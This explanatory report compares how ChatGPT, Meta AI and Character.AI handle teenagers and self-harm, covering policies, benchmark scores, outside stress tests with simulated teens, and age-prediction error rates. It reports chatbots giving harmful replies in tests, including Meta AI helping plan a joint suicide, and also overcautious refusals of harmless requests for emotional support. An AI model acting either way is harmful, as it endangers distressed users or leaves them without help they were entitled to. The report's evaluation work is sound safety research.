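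The six policies cover graphic violence, graphic sexual content, harmful body ideals, dangerous challenges, romantic or violent roleplay, and age-restricted goods, but not self-harm. OpenAI said the six are not its full set of internal policies, so the omission is little evidence of how ChatGPT handles the subject. However, other companies that build apps for teenagers have to write their own definition of self-harm, one of the hardest subjects. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, which advised on the policies, said many developers start from scratch.

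Writing such a definition is difficult because OpenAI's rules treat similar words differently depending on their purpose. A filter that blocked every mention of suicide would stop dangerous replies, but also school essays and replies to teenagers asking for help. A filter that blocked only instructions would let through a story that presents a death as beautiful. An overly broad filter can also undo good training by hiding the model's careful acknowledgement of a teenager's feelings, leaving the teenager with no answer when they most need one.

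### Four requests under the teen and adult rules

The table shows how each chatbot should respond to four requests under the published rules. Cells are marked "inferred" where the company has not addressed the request directly.

| Request | ChatGPT with an adult | ChatGPT with a teenager | Meta AI with a teenager |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user discloses suicidal thoughts | Acknowledges the feelings, stays in the conversation, suggests a trusted person and gives crisis contacts | Does the same, with more emphasis on a trusted adult | Acknowledges the feelings and directs the user to a helpline and a trusted adult, without an abrupt stop |
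| The user wants help with a short story that depicts a suicide | Helps, without instructions for suicide | Refuses under the September 2025 promise; under the December principles, may help if the story contains no instructions and does not romanticise the death (inferred) | May help within the 13+ standard; more likely to decline under Limited Content (inferred) |
| The user wants help with a school essay on suicide prevention | Helps with facts, warning signs and sources of support (inferred) | Helps with the same material, and may move the user to Study Mode (inferred) | Helps under the 13+ setting; may decline under Limited Content (inferred) |
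| The user wants to keep self-harm secret from family | Declines to help with hiding it and offers support (inferred) | Declines to teach ways of hiding it and suggests a trusted adult or professional | Declines and directs the user to support (inferred) |

The teen and adult versions of ChatGPT differ least in how they reply when a user discloses self-harm. Both should acknowledge the disclosure, stay in the conversation and refer the user to help. An adult mistakenly placed in the teen version would lose little here, though advice to talk to a parent or teacher might seem strange to a 45-year-old. A minor mistakenly placed in the adult version would mainly lose the teen protections that apply outside the reply.

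OpenAI's statements conflict on the request for a short story. Under Altman's version, the chatbot would not write it for a teenager. Under the December text, the teenager's story might differ from an adult's only in how it treats the death. For example, an adult novelist might want a narrator who finds suicide appealing, to show how that narrator is wrong. OpenAI has not published a rule on this exact case, but a teenager's request for the same narrator would be much closer to what it prohibits.

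The teen rules may affect the school essay for a reason unrelated to suicide. A teenager who asks ChatGPT to write the whole essay could trigger the homework reminder and end up in Study Mode, answering questions about the argument. A teenager who asks for an explanation of warning signs should get one, because the restriction on educational contexts bars instructions and romanticising, neither of which belongs in an essay on prevention. Refusing to explain them would be an error under the December principles, although the September promise, taken literally, would have required it.

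The adult cell for secrecy is based on a Model Spec example about eating rather than self-harm, in which a user asks how to restrict food without others noticing. The approved reply acknowledges the distress, describes hiding the problem as unhealthy and offers alternatives. OpenAI would presumably want a similar reply about self-harm. But OpenAI gives more weight to autonomy with adults, and an adult who prefers not to tell a sister about old scars is making an ordinary decision about privacy. The teen rule refers to "trusted" caregivers, which leaves some discretion when a teenager fears violence at home.

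A teenager might also ask the chatbot to keep the secret. OpenAI lists requests to keep secrets about unsafe behaviour among its higher-risk areas, but the principles contain no model answer. They require the chatbot to be open about what it can and cannot do, so ChatGPT should not promise secrecy to a teenager whose account is linked to a parent's, because the parent may receive an alert. An honest answer could stop the teenager from writing more, but promising secrecy would betray the teenager's trust if the parent were then alerted.

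### Does a refusal feel like rejection?

Critics of strict teen rules worry about how a refusal affects a teenager who has finally told someone about self-harm. According to the survey mentioned earlier, most young people who ask chatbots for mental health advice don't tell anyone they do so. If the chatbot refuses to discuss self-harm, the teenager may conclude that the subject is shameful or that the next person they tell will also refuse to talk about it.

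OpenAI and Meta have both accepted much of this objection. OpenAI classes an abrupt change of subject as a violation, and Meta adjusted its assistant after clinicians reviewed its replies. The clinicians specialise in this age group, so their opinion deserves some weight, but they judged only the text of the replies. Neither company's announcement cites an experiment in which researchers gave distressed teenagers different replies and tracked what they did next, so the claim that a warmer reply leads more of them to seek help still rests on expert judgement.

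A serious objection to never ending the conversation is that a teenager may take suicidal thoughts to the chatbot every night, and the comfort may make it easier to put off telling a person. In the Raine lawsuit, the parents fault OpenAI for never stopping their son's conversations. The Model Spec now forbids the model to stop such conversations.

Part of the disagreement goes away if the chatbot refuses the request but continues the conversation. It can decline to write a scene and still ask the teenager how they are, which may be more useful than the finished story if the teenager has put their own situation into a character. The December principles require something close to this: the chatbot acknowledges the concern, declines the unsafe part, offers an alternative and suggests a person to talk to. The objection is strong against Meta's original rule and a literal reading of Altman's promise,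 but fairly weak against this gentler kind of refusal. A teenager who only wanted to write a story may still resent being asked how they are feeling.

The gentler refusal does not settle what should happen when the same teenager comes back for weeks. OpenAI's restrictions on emotional reliance address part of the problem, and the company wants the model to "reinforce healthy boundaries" when a teenager seems to need more support. But the December principles set no threshold, such as a conversation length or number of disclosures, beyond which another supportive reply is no longer enough. The instruction to err on the side of caution does not help much either, because it is unclear whether continuing or ending the conversation is more cautious.

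Meta's Limited Content setting makes the assistant decline to respond more often, and parents who are already worried about a teenager have the most reason to choose it. Unless Meta exempts conversations about suicide and self-harm from the extra refusals, some of the teenagers who most need a reply could be the most likely to have a conversation cut short.

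## Do the teen rules hold when researchers test them?

In August 2026, almost a year after Altman promised separate rules, OpenAI published its first scores for how its models treat users under 18. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of two models that replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT that month, gave an acceptable reply in 98.7% of difficult test cases involving teens and self-harm. Independent researchers report much worse results. In the largest study, chatbots that had been told the user was a teenager failed to respond properly to self-harm about three-quarters of the time. Both figures can be right, because OpenAI counted only forbidden content as a failure, while the researchers also counted missing help.

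### What OpenAI's under-18 scores measure

OpenAI's measure, "not_unsafe", is the share of replies that contain nothing its policy disallows, so a perfect score is 1.0. Other language models grade the replies, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). For the under-18 tests, OpenAI applies its teen standards and picks difficult cases from real ChatGPT use, including some in which the user is trying to get round the rules.

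| Under-18 category | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.958 | 0.977 | 0.987 | 0.977 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.927 | 0.937 | 0.921 | 0.927 |
| Eating disorders | 0.637 | 0.635 | 0.808 | 0.810 |
| Age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges | 0.705 | 0.725 | 0.865 | 0.857 |

Sol performs best on self-harm. It is weak on eating disorders, where almost one in five replies to these hard cases broke the teen standard even after a large improvement.

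OpenAI also writes that it found no statistically significant differences from the GPT-5.5 models, so the rise in the self-harm score from 0.958 to 0.987 may be chance. That finding is harder to reconcile with the eating disorder score, which rose by 17 points. OpenAI does not say how many cases it tested, but if that difference was not significant and the cases were independent, a standard calculation gives a test set of about 50 cases or fewer. In a self-harm set of that size, the old and new models would differ by one or two replies.

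OpenAI runs these tests on the model alone, without the filters and other safeguards around it in ChatGPT. A teenager might therefore never see some of the replies that failed.

Sol scores 0.934 on the general self-harm benchmark, which OpenAI publishes in the same document. The teen and general tests use different conversations and standards, so comparing their scores doesn't show whether ChatGPT is safer with teenagers than with adults. An easier set of cases can produce a higher score even under stricter rules.

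Neither score measures the failure rate in everyday use. OpenAI built the general benchmark around cases its existing models were getting wrong, and it warns against reading the under-18 results as estimates of how often problems occur. Scores on such cases can also change a lot with a single update, as in October 2025, when ChatGPT's score for emotional reliance rose from 0.507 to 0.976.

A more basic limitation is that the measure tests for content a reply should not contain, so a reply that gives only a helpline number would probably pass, although the Model Spec treats such a reply as a mistake.

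### Longer conversations

OpenAI also tests its models in long simulated conversations. A language model plays a user who keeps pushing and responds to the chatbot's latest message, and graders check every chatbot reply. On self-harm, the score fell from 0.967 for the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant to 0.901 for GPT-5.6 Sol, a statistically significant drop. The share of replies that broke the policy tripled, from 3.3% to 9.9%. In a conversation with 30 replies, that would average about three violations instead of one, though the violations may cluster in a few conversations.

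OpenAI responded that its online experiments had shown no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm, and said it would investigate the discrepancy. The online result deserves some weight because real users are rarely as persistent as a simulated adversary. But long conversations about self-harm are a small part of traffic, so an online experiment can miss a rise in these cases unless it is very large, and OpenAI gave no figures for its experiments.

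The long simulated tests had no teen version, so none of OpenAI's evidence covers long conversations with teenagers. This gap is important because the Raine complaint concerns months of conversation. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens 12 days after publishing these results. It has since released a newer model, described in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), so the August scores are not for its latest system.

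### Tests with teen accounts

Outside testers can open an account with a teenager's age and record how a product responds with its filters in place. Common Sense Media (2025) tested Meta AI this way and published the results on 28 August 2025. *Meta AI*, the full assessment, describes testers explicitly disclosing active self-harm and receiving no crisis resources. When prompted, the chatbot also took part in planning a joint suicide. Yet it often answered harmless requests for emotional support with "Sorry, I can't help".

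These examples show that Meta's safeguards could fail badly in both directions, but not how often, because Common Sense Media does not say how many conversations it tested. Its own testers judged the replies, and on the day of publication it launched a petition to keep children off Meta's AI companions. Meta has since revised its teen rules and the assistant's replies.

A second assessment, Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025), covered four chatbots. Testers worked with psychiatrists at Stanford's Brainstorm Lab and used teen accounts on ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI, with parental controls or supervision switched on for the first two. The fourth, Anthropic's Claude, has no teen version because its terms require users to be adults. The testers tried scenarios covering 13 conditions, from anxiety to suicidal ideation, in both single messages and extended conversations.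 The methodology section does not give the number of either.

All four chatbots had improved at answering clear statements about suicide and self-harm. They did much worse when the signs emerged gradually, as they might with a real teenager. The testers called these signs "missed breadcrumbs." The chatbot would turn to a side issue, or offer general advice when it should have urged the teenager to get help.

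A Meta spokesperson told Education Week (2025) that the test came before important updates. Another company objected that the assessment left out its hotlines, break reminders and parental notifications. Common Sense Media deliberately excluded notifications, so that part of the objection is fair if the assessment is meant to cover the whole product, but it is not a defence of the replies themselves. Both assessments also predate OpenAI's Under-18 Principles, so neither tests whether those principles work.

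The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ChatGPT using a fictional profile of a 13-year-old struggling with self-harm. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a 2026 review, reports that 44% of the replies were harmful and that some contained dangerous instructions. No other test in this group produced a percentage. OpenAI has since replaced the model and rewritten the teen rules.

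### Thousands of simulated teenagers

Researchers can now use language models to simulate the teenager, which makes much larger tests possible. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 configurations of current models, including OpenAI's, Meta's, Google's and Anthropic's, in 32,555 conversations. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios about teenagers aged 13 to 17. At key moments, the software copied the conversation and continued each copy with a different response from the simulated teenager, who might accept help in one and refuse it in another. Another language model then graded the chatbot against 22 safety criteria.

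The researchers ran the scenarios with and without a hidden instruction that told the chatbot the user was 13 to 17 and set out rules derived from OpenAI's Under-18 Principles. With the instruction, the overall failure rate fell from 43.3% to 24.9%, and all 18 configurations improved. This is the best evidence so far that telling a model it is talking to a teenager and how to behave changes what it writes.

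But the improvement was smallest on the problems that matter most for a self-harm policy. Failures to discourage emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%. Failures on suicide, self-harm and other acute dangers together fell from about 37% to 24.5%, based on adding up the counts for individual models. With or without the instruction, chatbots missed indirect signs of suicide risk in 52% of cases and mishandled self-harm in about three-quarters. The instruction worked well on behaviour it explicitly forbade but did little to help chatbots notice hints or ask follow-up questions.

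The self-harm criterion also explains most of the gap from OpenAI's 0.987. To pass, a chatbot has to check for suicidal intent and injury after a teenager mentions recent self-harm, so a kind reply with no dangerous content fails if it does not ask about both.

The counting method also raises the failure rates. Mock and colleagues marked a chatbot as failing a criterion if it failed in any version of a scenario, and each scenario had about nine versions on average. If a chatbot failed one version in ten at random, it would fail at least one of nine in about 61% of scenarios. The real effect is smaller because the versions share much of their text. Still, when the researchers compared individual versions in which the teenager accepted or declined help, failure rates were only 20% to 24% without the instruction and about 13% with it.

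The conversations without the instruction resemble those of a missed minor, who writes like a teenager to a model that has not been told their age. In acute situations, the instruction made little difference for OpenAI's models. GPT-5.6 Luna failed 23.0% of the time without it and 18.1% with it, while GPT-6.1 Sol failed 15.4% of the time without it and 12.7% with it. By a rough calculation, both differences could be due to chance. Such small differences fit OpenAI's rules, which ask for nearly the same reply to a suicidal teenager as to a suicidal adult. A missed minor would lose more with Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, whose failure rate at its lowest reasoning setting fell from 33.5% to 19.8% with the instruction.

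In the copied conversations, a teenager's refusal to involve anyone else raised failures on emotional dependence by 17.6 percentage points without the instruction, but only 1.6 points with it. That is a real benefit, because a teenager who won't tell anyone is most likely to keep relying on the chatbot.

Nine of the chatbots save the reasoning they produce before a reply. In 6% of cases, this reasoning mentioned the risk and then a decision to skip or delay a step the criteria required, almost always because the teenager had already refused it. The grader failed 68% of those replies. Some of the failed replies may have been reasonable, since a good counsellor sometimes backs off too, and the clinicians who helped design the study disagreed about when asking more questions does harm.

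Their disagreement limits how precise these percentages can be. In a check on 30 conversations, the grading model matched the clinicians' majority view in 91% of judgements. Most of those judgements were about whether a criterion applied at all. Only 58 were about the quality of a reply, and on those the agreement was moderate, at 0.66 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested the public versions of six products instead of the bare models. In each of 960 conversations, a language model played a teenage boy, a teenage girl or one of four adults in a suicidal crisis. GPT-5.4 graded the transcripts. Five or more harmful behaviours appeared in 10.0% of conversations with Claude Sonnet 5, 16.7% with GPT-5.5, 35.8% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 82.5% with Grok 4.3. The figure ranged from 85.0% to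 92.5% across three Character.AI personas.

These figures combine all ages, and the researchers used the ordinary mode open to any user. A simulated teenager in that mode resembles a minor the platform has failed to identify. This matters for Character.AI, whose main protection for teenagers is to keep them out of open-ended chat. Tests like this can show what a teenager who gets into that chat may find, but not how well Character.AI keeps teenagers out.

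GPT-5.5 showed five or more harmful behaviours in 10.0% of conversations where the user described a plan, compared with 23.3% where the user had only passive suicidal thoughts. Liao and colleagues caution that the grader or the simulated user may explain part of this difference. But Common Sense Media's psychiatrists and the larger study's clinicians, using other methods, also found that chatbots respond better to explicit danger than to hints. OpenAI's teen rules do not target this weakness, since most of them specify what the model should do once it has recognised a problem.

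Simulated teenagers may differ from real ones, and no teenagers checked the messages in the largest study. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review, cites a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 14.7% reported that a chatbot had encouraged them to self-harm. These answers depend on memory and on what each teenager counts as encouragement, but they suggest that harmful replies also occur outside researchers' tests.

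### The missing comparison between teen and adult accounts

To test a split policy directly, researchers would send the same messages from a teen account and an adult account on the same product, then compare the replies. None of these studies does that. Clark (2025), in *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, tested 10 therapy and companion bots with three fictional teenagers but no adults. *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* covers companion apps and general assistants, but only in adolescent crises. Liao and colleagues included adults, but their characters differ in many ways besides age, such as whether they have lost a job or been bereaved.

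The study that matches wording most closely concerns younger children. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) put the same 500 questions to 13 models, first with no sign of the user's age and then with an instruction that the user was a child aged 7 to 11. It also tested versions with hints that a child was writing. Self-harm and mental health was one of ten topics. On a five-point scale, the average score rose by 0.89 with the hints and by 1.67 with the stated age.

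Part of that gain comes from how the replies were graded. The researchers scored every reply for its suitability for a child, so a model that had no sign that the user was a child lost marks for writing to an adult. Mock and colleagues graded both conditions by teen criteria, so their comparison has a milder version of the same problem.

Arif and colleagues also found that advice to turn to a trusted adult can be risky. Of 65 replies to questions in which a parent or relative might be causing harm, about a quarter recommended a parent or family member without qualification, and fewer than a third explicitly suggested someone outside the situation. Teenagers may describe such problems more clearly than a nine-year-old would, but OpenAI's teen rules rely heavily on the same advice.

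| Test | How the chatbot could tell the user's age | Size | Grader | Changes since the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media, August 2025 | Teen accounts | No count given | Its own testers | Meta changed its rules and paused AI characters for teenagers |
| Common Sense Media, November 2025 | Teen accounts, except on Claude | No count in the methodology | Testers and psychiatrists | OpenAI added its Under-18 Principles and replaced the model; Meta revised its replies |
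| Arif and colleagues, May 2026 | No sign, hints or a stated age | 500 questions in each setting | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Tested models directly, not a consumer product |
| Liao and colleagues, October 2026 | The simulated user's messages | 960 conversations | GPT-5.4 | OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in August 2026 |
| Mock and colleagues, November 2026 | Messages, with a stated age in half the conversations | 32,555 conversations | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Little time for changes |

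A direct test would need more conversations than a small team can conduct by hand. Suppose 10% of replies to the adult account fail and the teen rules cut that to 5%. Researchers would need about 430 conversations on each account to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would also have to grade the replies twice, once against standards that apply at any age, such as giving crisis contacts and withholding instructions, and once against standards that apply only to teenagers. If graders used the teen standard alone, they would mark down adult replies for content that the adult rules allow.

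The test should also include harmless requests, such as the short story and the school essay. Otherwise a teen version that refused everything could get an excellent score. OpenAI is in the best position to run the test because it already has the cases and can switch the under-18 setting on and off. It has published the scores with the setting on.

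## How does a company decide who is a teenager, and how often is it wrong?

Companies have four main ways to identify users under 18, and the more reliable ones generally require more from the user. The best-known figure for the accuracy of OpenAI's age prediction comes from the Wall Street Journal rather than the company. The newspaper reported in March 2026 that the system had at times misclassified about 12% of minors as adults.

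### From a typed birthday to an identity document

The least intrusive method is to ask users their age. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), anyone who gives an age under 18 at sign-up automatically gets extra safeguards. Asking burdens adults very little, but a company that uses no other method cannot tell how many teenagers give a false age.

OpenAI's age-prediction model uses the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, when the user is active and how they use the account over time. OpenAI's help page also lists the general topics a user talks about. Each signal is weak on its own; many adults ask about algebra, for example. But some combinations are more common among younger users, so the model can use them to estimate the probability that a user is a teenager. OpenAI then has to choose a threshold above which an account goes into the teen experience.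 Neither its announcement nor its help page gives that threshold.

In facial estimation, the user submits a selfie, a model estimates their age from it, and the company compares the estimate with a cutoff. This does not require identifying the user, but they do have to show the company their face. Faces also change little between 17 and 18.

Checking an identity document is the most intrusive of the four methods and the most useful near an eighteenth birthday, because it gives a date of birth instead of an estimate. Persona, the company that verifies ages for OpenAI, checks that date and compares the photo on the document with a selfie. This method doesn't work for adults who have no document or don't want to send one.

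Companies can combine these methods so that fewer people have to show a document. *Persona*, a case study from Australia's Age Assurance Technology Trial, describes a system of the same name that starts with a selfie and requires a document only if the estimated age is close to the limit or the image is poor.

### How OpenAI moves accounts between the two versions

As planned, OpenAI defaults to the teen experience when it is unsure of a user's age. Its predictions also change over time, so an adult's account can switch to the teen version even after a year of normal use. The user then gets an email and a prompt in ChatGPT to verify their age. The account stays active, and the settings show which age group it belongs to.

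An adult wrongly placed in the teen version can return to the adult version by verifying their age with Persona, which asks for a live selfie, a document or both, depending on the country. OpenAI says Persona deletes these within seven days. After verification, OpenAI stops predicting that account's age. In January OpenAI promised that such adults would always have a fast and simple way back. According to its help page, however, adults moved by an updated prediction can verify at any time, but for other users the option depends on the account.

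OpenAI is also gradually starting to move users automatically from its teen policy to its adult one when it identifies them as having turned 18. It notifies both the teenager and any linked parent. If the system is wrong and the user is still under 18, the parent can't correct it, because OpenAI accepts verification only from the teenager. If the teenager verifies after the move, the parent may have to set up the link again.

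A parent usually knows a child's date of birth, so OpenAI could let a linked parent pause the move to the adult policy until the user verifies their age. Some parents would misuse this to keep a child who had turned 18 under the teen policy, but an identity document would settle the dispute.

### Character.AI and Meta

In October 2025, Character.AI promised that by 25 November it would identify its users under 18 and stop their open-ended conversations with chatbots. Megan Garcia, who was suing the company at the time, called its age check "meaningless without transparency" about the method, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025).

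Character.AI's model estimates age partly from the characters a person chooses to talk with, a signal that a general assistant such as ChatGPT doesn't have. This signal is probably somewhat useful, but it could mislead in the cases that matter for a self-harm policy. For example, a distressed teenager who talks to a therapist character every evening may look older than one who talks to cartoon heroes, while an adult fan of a school drama may look younger.

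Meta also looks for teenagers who have given an adult birthday. In January 2026, it announced a pause on AI characters for teen accounts and for "people who claim to be adults but who we suspect are teens", according to Engadget's *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters* (2026). Meta did not say how strong the suspicion must be. A company that acts on slight suspicion will catch more teenagers but also block more adults.

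### The report that 12% of minors passed as adults

The Wall Street Journal's figure appeared in an article about a different product, a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT write erotica. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* cites the Journal's finding that the age system "at times" mistook minors for adults in roughly 12% of cases, and gives the number of under-18 users as about 100 million a week. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* gives the same 12% but omits "at times".

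Leaving out those two words makes 12% look like the normal error rate, when it could describe a bad week or an early version of the model. OpenAI has said that it keeps refining the system. No later figure appears to have replaced the 12%, and on its help page OpenAI says only that age prediction "is not perfect".

Neither account explains how OpenAI established users' true ages, which is difficult when users have lied. It is also unclear which minors the 12% covers. Teenagers who give their real age at sign-up get the teen experience anyway, so a wrong prediction matters mostly for those who don't. If half of the 100 million minors had given their real age and the 12% applied only to the rest, the system would miss 6 million instead of 12 million.

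If OpenAI was already sending doubtful cases to the teen experience when the errors occurred, the system had classified most of the missed minors as adults with high confidence. Treating slightly more cases as doubtful would then catch few of them, and OpenAI would need better signals or a much stricter threshold.

There is no published rate for how often adults are wrongly placed in the teen version. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* collected complaints from adults this had happened to, some of them long-standing subscribers. One wrote that they would cancel their subscription and delete their account if OpenAI asked for a selfie. These complaints show that the error happens but not how often, because adults who were placed correctly have no reason to post about it.

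### Selfie checks are weakest near 18

The Australian trial tested Persona's facial estimation in 2025. Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Age Estimation Test Report* (2025) compares the software's estimates with people's real ages, using a set of more than 1,100 selfie portraits and additional images from schools. For a cutoff at 18, the results were these:

| Actual age | Images | Judged 18 or older | Judged under 18 |
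|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 226 | 8% | 92% |
| 15 | 72 | 10% | 90% |
| 16 | 135 | 34% | 66% |
| 17 | 167 | 53% | 47% |
| 18 | 360 | 74% | 26% |
| 19 | 353 | 63% | 37% |
| 20 | 204 | 75% | 25% |
| 21 | 48 | 96% | 4% |

For 17-year-olds, the result was right about half the time. The average error at that age was only a year and a half, which is impressive for an estimate from one photograph but more than enough to classify a 17-year-old as an adult. By comparison, people get such threshold judgements right roughly 60% to 70% of the time, according to the report. In a separate school test, 13 of 22 students aged 17 passed as adults, though the sample is too small to be strong evidence.

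The testers deliberately left out the usual remedy, a buffer. With a two-year buffer, a person would have to look at least 20 to pass on a selfie alone, and everyone else would have to show a document. According to the trial, reliable use needs a buffer of at least two to three years. The 53% shows that a check meant to let misplaced adults out of the teen version could also let out older teenagers if the buffer is too small. It is not an estimate of how many 17-year-olds get out of ChatGPT's teen version, because OpenAI's announcement and help page don't say what buffer it applies.

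The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested many more algorithms with a much larger buffer. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) reports how they performed on around eleven million photographs from visa applications, arrests, border crossings and immigration offices. The August 2025 edition covers 33 algorithms, but not Persona's. One of the tests, Challenge-25, copies the rule in some shops that anyone buying alcohol who looks under 25 must show proof of age.

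On the immigration office photos, the best algorithm classified 1.9% of 17-year-olds as 25 or older, and the worst 52%. But the best algorithm also classified only 3% of 18-year-olds and 10% of 20-year-olds as 25 or older, so nearly all young adults would have had to produce a document. In NIST's update of 15 May 2026, the lowest Challenge-25 error was 1.7%, give or take one percentage point, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. That is close to the best result of the year before.

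These are also fairly good photographs, taken by officials in an office. The algorithms did worse on webcam pictures from border crossings, and a selfie in a dim bedroom may be even harder to judge. But a person taking a live selfie can try again, which the NIST test did not allow.

### Girls and people with darker skin

Of the 33 algorithms NIST tested, 30 had a higher error rate for girls aged 14 to 17 than for boys on the Challenge-25 test. One, from the British company Yoti, judged 5.6% of the girls and 0.8% of the boys to be 25 or older. Three algorithms did worse on boys, so the gap is not inevitable, and Biometric Update reported that differences between groups were shrinking in the newest entries. One of these, from Entrust, wrongly judged 6.0% of women and 12.8% of men to be too young. An algorithm that tends to overestimate the ages of women and girls would pass more girls than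 boys as adults and wrongly judge more men than women to be too young.

NIST compares people by region of birth rather than skin tone, which Hanaoka and colleagues consider technically difficult to recover from a photograph. One algorithm classified 27% of 17-year-old boys born in West Africa as 25 or older, compared with 3% of those born in Eastern Europe.

The Australian testers sorted their images by skin tone. With a cutoff at 18, Persona's software wrongly passed 22.9% of minors with the darkest skin as adults, and 13.6% of those with the lightest. It wrongly blocked 9.9% of adults with the darkest skin and 27.8% of those with the lightest. The commentary in the report gives slightly different figures for adults but the same pattern. The software apparently tended to judge people with darker skin to be older.

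Only 206 images were in the darkest group, and the groups may have contained different mixes of ages, so the exact gaps are uncertain. Total accuracy was highest for the darkest group, at 83.5%, so a company that checked only total accuracy would not notice that Black teenagers were more likely to lose the protections meant for teenagers.

The findings above all concern estimating age from faces. OpenAI predicts age from users' behaviour, and there seems to be no comparable outside test of how its accuracy varies by sex, ethnicity or age.

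### A worked example with 800 million users

ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in January 2026, according to ARY News' *OpenAI rolls out age prediction on ChatGPT*. Suppose 100 million are minors and 700 million are adults, and the system classifies 12% of the minors as adults and 3% of the adults as minors. The 3% figure is an assumption, since nobody has published one.

The system then correctly places 88 million minors in the teen version and misses 12 million. It also puts 21 million adults there by mistake. Adults therefore make up about 19% of the teen version's 109 million users, even though the system classifies about 97% of adults correctly. This happens because adults outnumber minors seven to one in this example, so even a small error rate misplaces many of them.

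The result depends heavily on the assumed 3%. The teen group is 93% minors if the system misplaces 1% of adults, but only 56% if it misplaces 10%.

OpenAI can reduce one error by accepting more of the other. If it lowers the probability at which an account counts as a teenager's, it catches more minors and sweeps in more adults. To see roughly how fast the price rises, suppose that the model gives every account a score, and that the scores of minors and adults form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. Fixing the overlap so that one threshold gives 12% and 3%, other thresholds give these results:

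| Share of minors missed | Missed minors | Share of adults misplaced | Misplaced adults | Minors as a share of the teen group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 million | 1.3% | 9 million | 89% |
| 12% | 12 million | 3.0% | 21 million | 81% |
| 5% | 5 million | 7.9% | 55 million | 63% |
| 2% | 2 million | 15.8% | 111 million | 47% |

Lowering the share of minors missed from 12% to 5% protects 7 million more minors and misclassifies about 34 million more adults, or about five adults for each minor. Lowering it from 5% to 2% misclassifies about 18 more adults for each additional minor protected. The real curves will have different shapes, but this ratio will generally rise as fewer minors are missed, because the last ones to be identified are those who look most like adults.

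The Persona test shows the same tradeoff with real data. When the testers lowered the cutoff to 16, the software wrongly blocked 2% of 18-year-olds instead of 26%, but it also passed 89% of 17-year-olds instead of 53%.

Only a better model reduces both errors at once. Verification can correct the placement of some adults, but it can also move minors into the adult version. If 5% of the 88 million correctly placed minors tried a selfie check and a third of them passed, about 1.5 million more minors would get the adult version. Roughly a third of 16-year-olds passed in the Persona test without a buffer, and a sensible buffer would lower that rate.

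### What the errors mean for someone in crisis

ChatGPT replies to suicidal teenagers and adults in much the same way, so a minor mistaken for an adult mainly loses protections outside the conversation. A 16-year-old whom the system wrongly moves to the adult version loses the parental link and its alerts, and OpenAI may then treat the teenager as a suicidal adult, whose family it has no default reason to contact. If one user in 1,000 were in acute distress in a given week (a figure chosen for illustration), 12,000 of the missed minors in the example above would be in acute distress. Many of them would have had no linked parent to alert even if the system had judged their age correctly.

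On the same assumption, 21,000 adults misclassified as teenagers would be in acute distress. They could lose help with a piece of writing that depicts self-harm. OpenAI's January announcement included such depictions in the content that the teen experience restricts, although the current help page leaves them out. A person who writes to cope might end the conversation after a sudden refusal followed by a request for a selfie.

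Adults wrongly placed in the teen group are unlikely to set off a parental alert, because few have an account linked to a parent. They face a greater risk from Altman's plan to contact the authorities in an emergency when OpenAI cannot reach a minor's parents. OpenAI would have no parents on file for a 40-year-old in the teen group, so reviewers who treated the age group as fact might involve the police where the adult rules would have left the decision to the user. Reviewers should therefore look for other signs of age before acting, particularly when one in five people in the group may be an adult.

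The same 12% error rate would do more harm at Character.AI than at OpenAI, because a minor mistaken for an adult keeps open-ended chat there, and an adult mistaken for a minor loses it altogether. Meta blocks suspected teenagers from its AI characters but lets them keep the general assistant. Errors at OpenAI would do more harm if ChatGPT's adult version became less restricted. This was part of the objection to adult mode, which OpenAI postponed indefinitely in March 2026.

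For conversations about suicide, these differences favour OpenAI being fairly quick to treat a user as a teen, since an adult mistaken for a teen still gets a supportive reply, while a teen mistaken for an adult may lose the only route to a parent. But the same threshold applies to the rest of the teen experience, so adults mistaken for teens face its other restrictions even if they never mention suicide. OpenAI could avoid some of this by using different thresholds for different protections. For example, a 40% chance that the user is a minor might justify refusing to describe a dangerous challenge but not telephoning anyone.

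### Nobody appears to have measured accuracy in a crisis

The 12% is an average over all minors, and those in crisis may behave differently. They may use ChatGPT at unusual hours because they cannot sleep, or open a new account to keep a conversation separate, which gives the model almost no history. Their topics may also change from homework to medication, loneliness or a parent's divorce.

These changes could push the prediction either way. A new account should make the system less confident, and OpenAI's rule is then to apply the teen experience, which is right for a minor but wrong for an adult. TechRadar suggested that late-night use might also make an adult look younger, although OpenAI says only that time of day is one of its signals. A teenager who writes seriously about illness or death could look older.

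Even a large problem would barely show in the average. Suppose again that one minor in 1,000 is in acute distress, but that the system misses 24% of them instead of 12%. It would then miss 24,000 minors in distress, twice as many as before, but the overall miss rate would rise by only about 0.01 percentage points.

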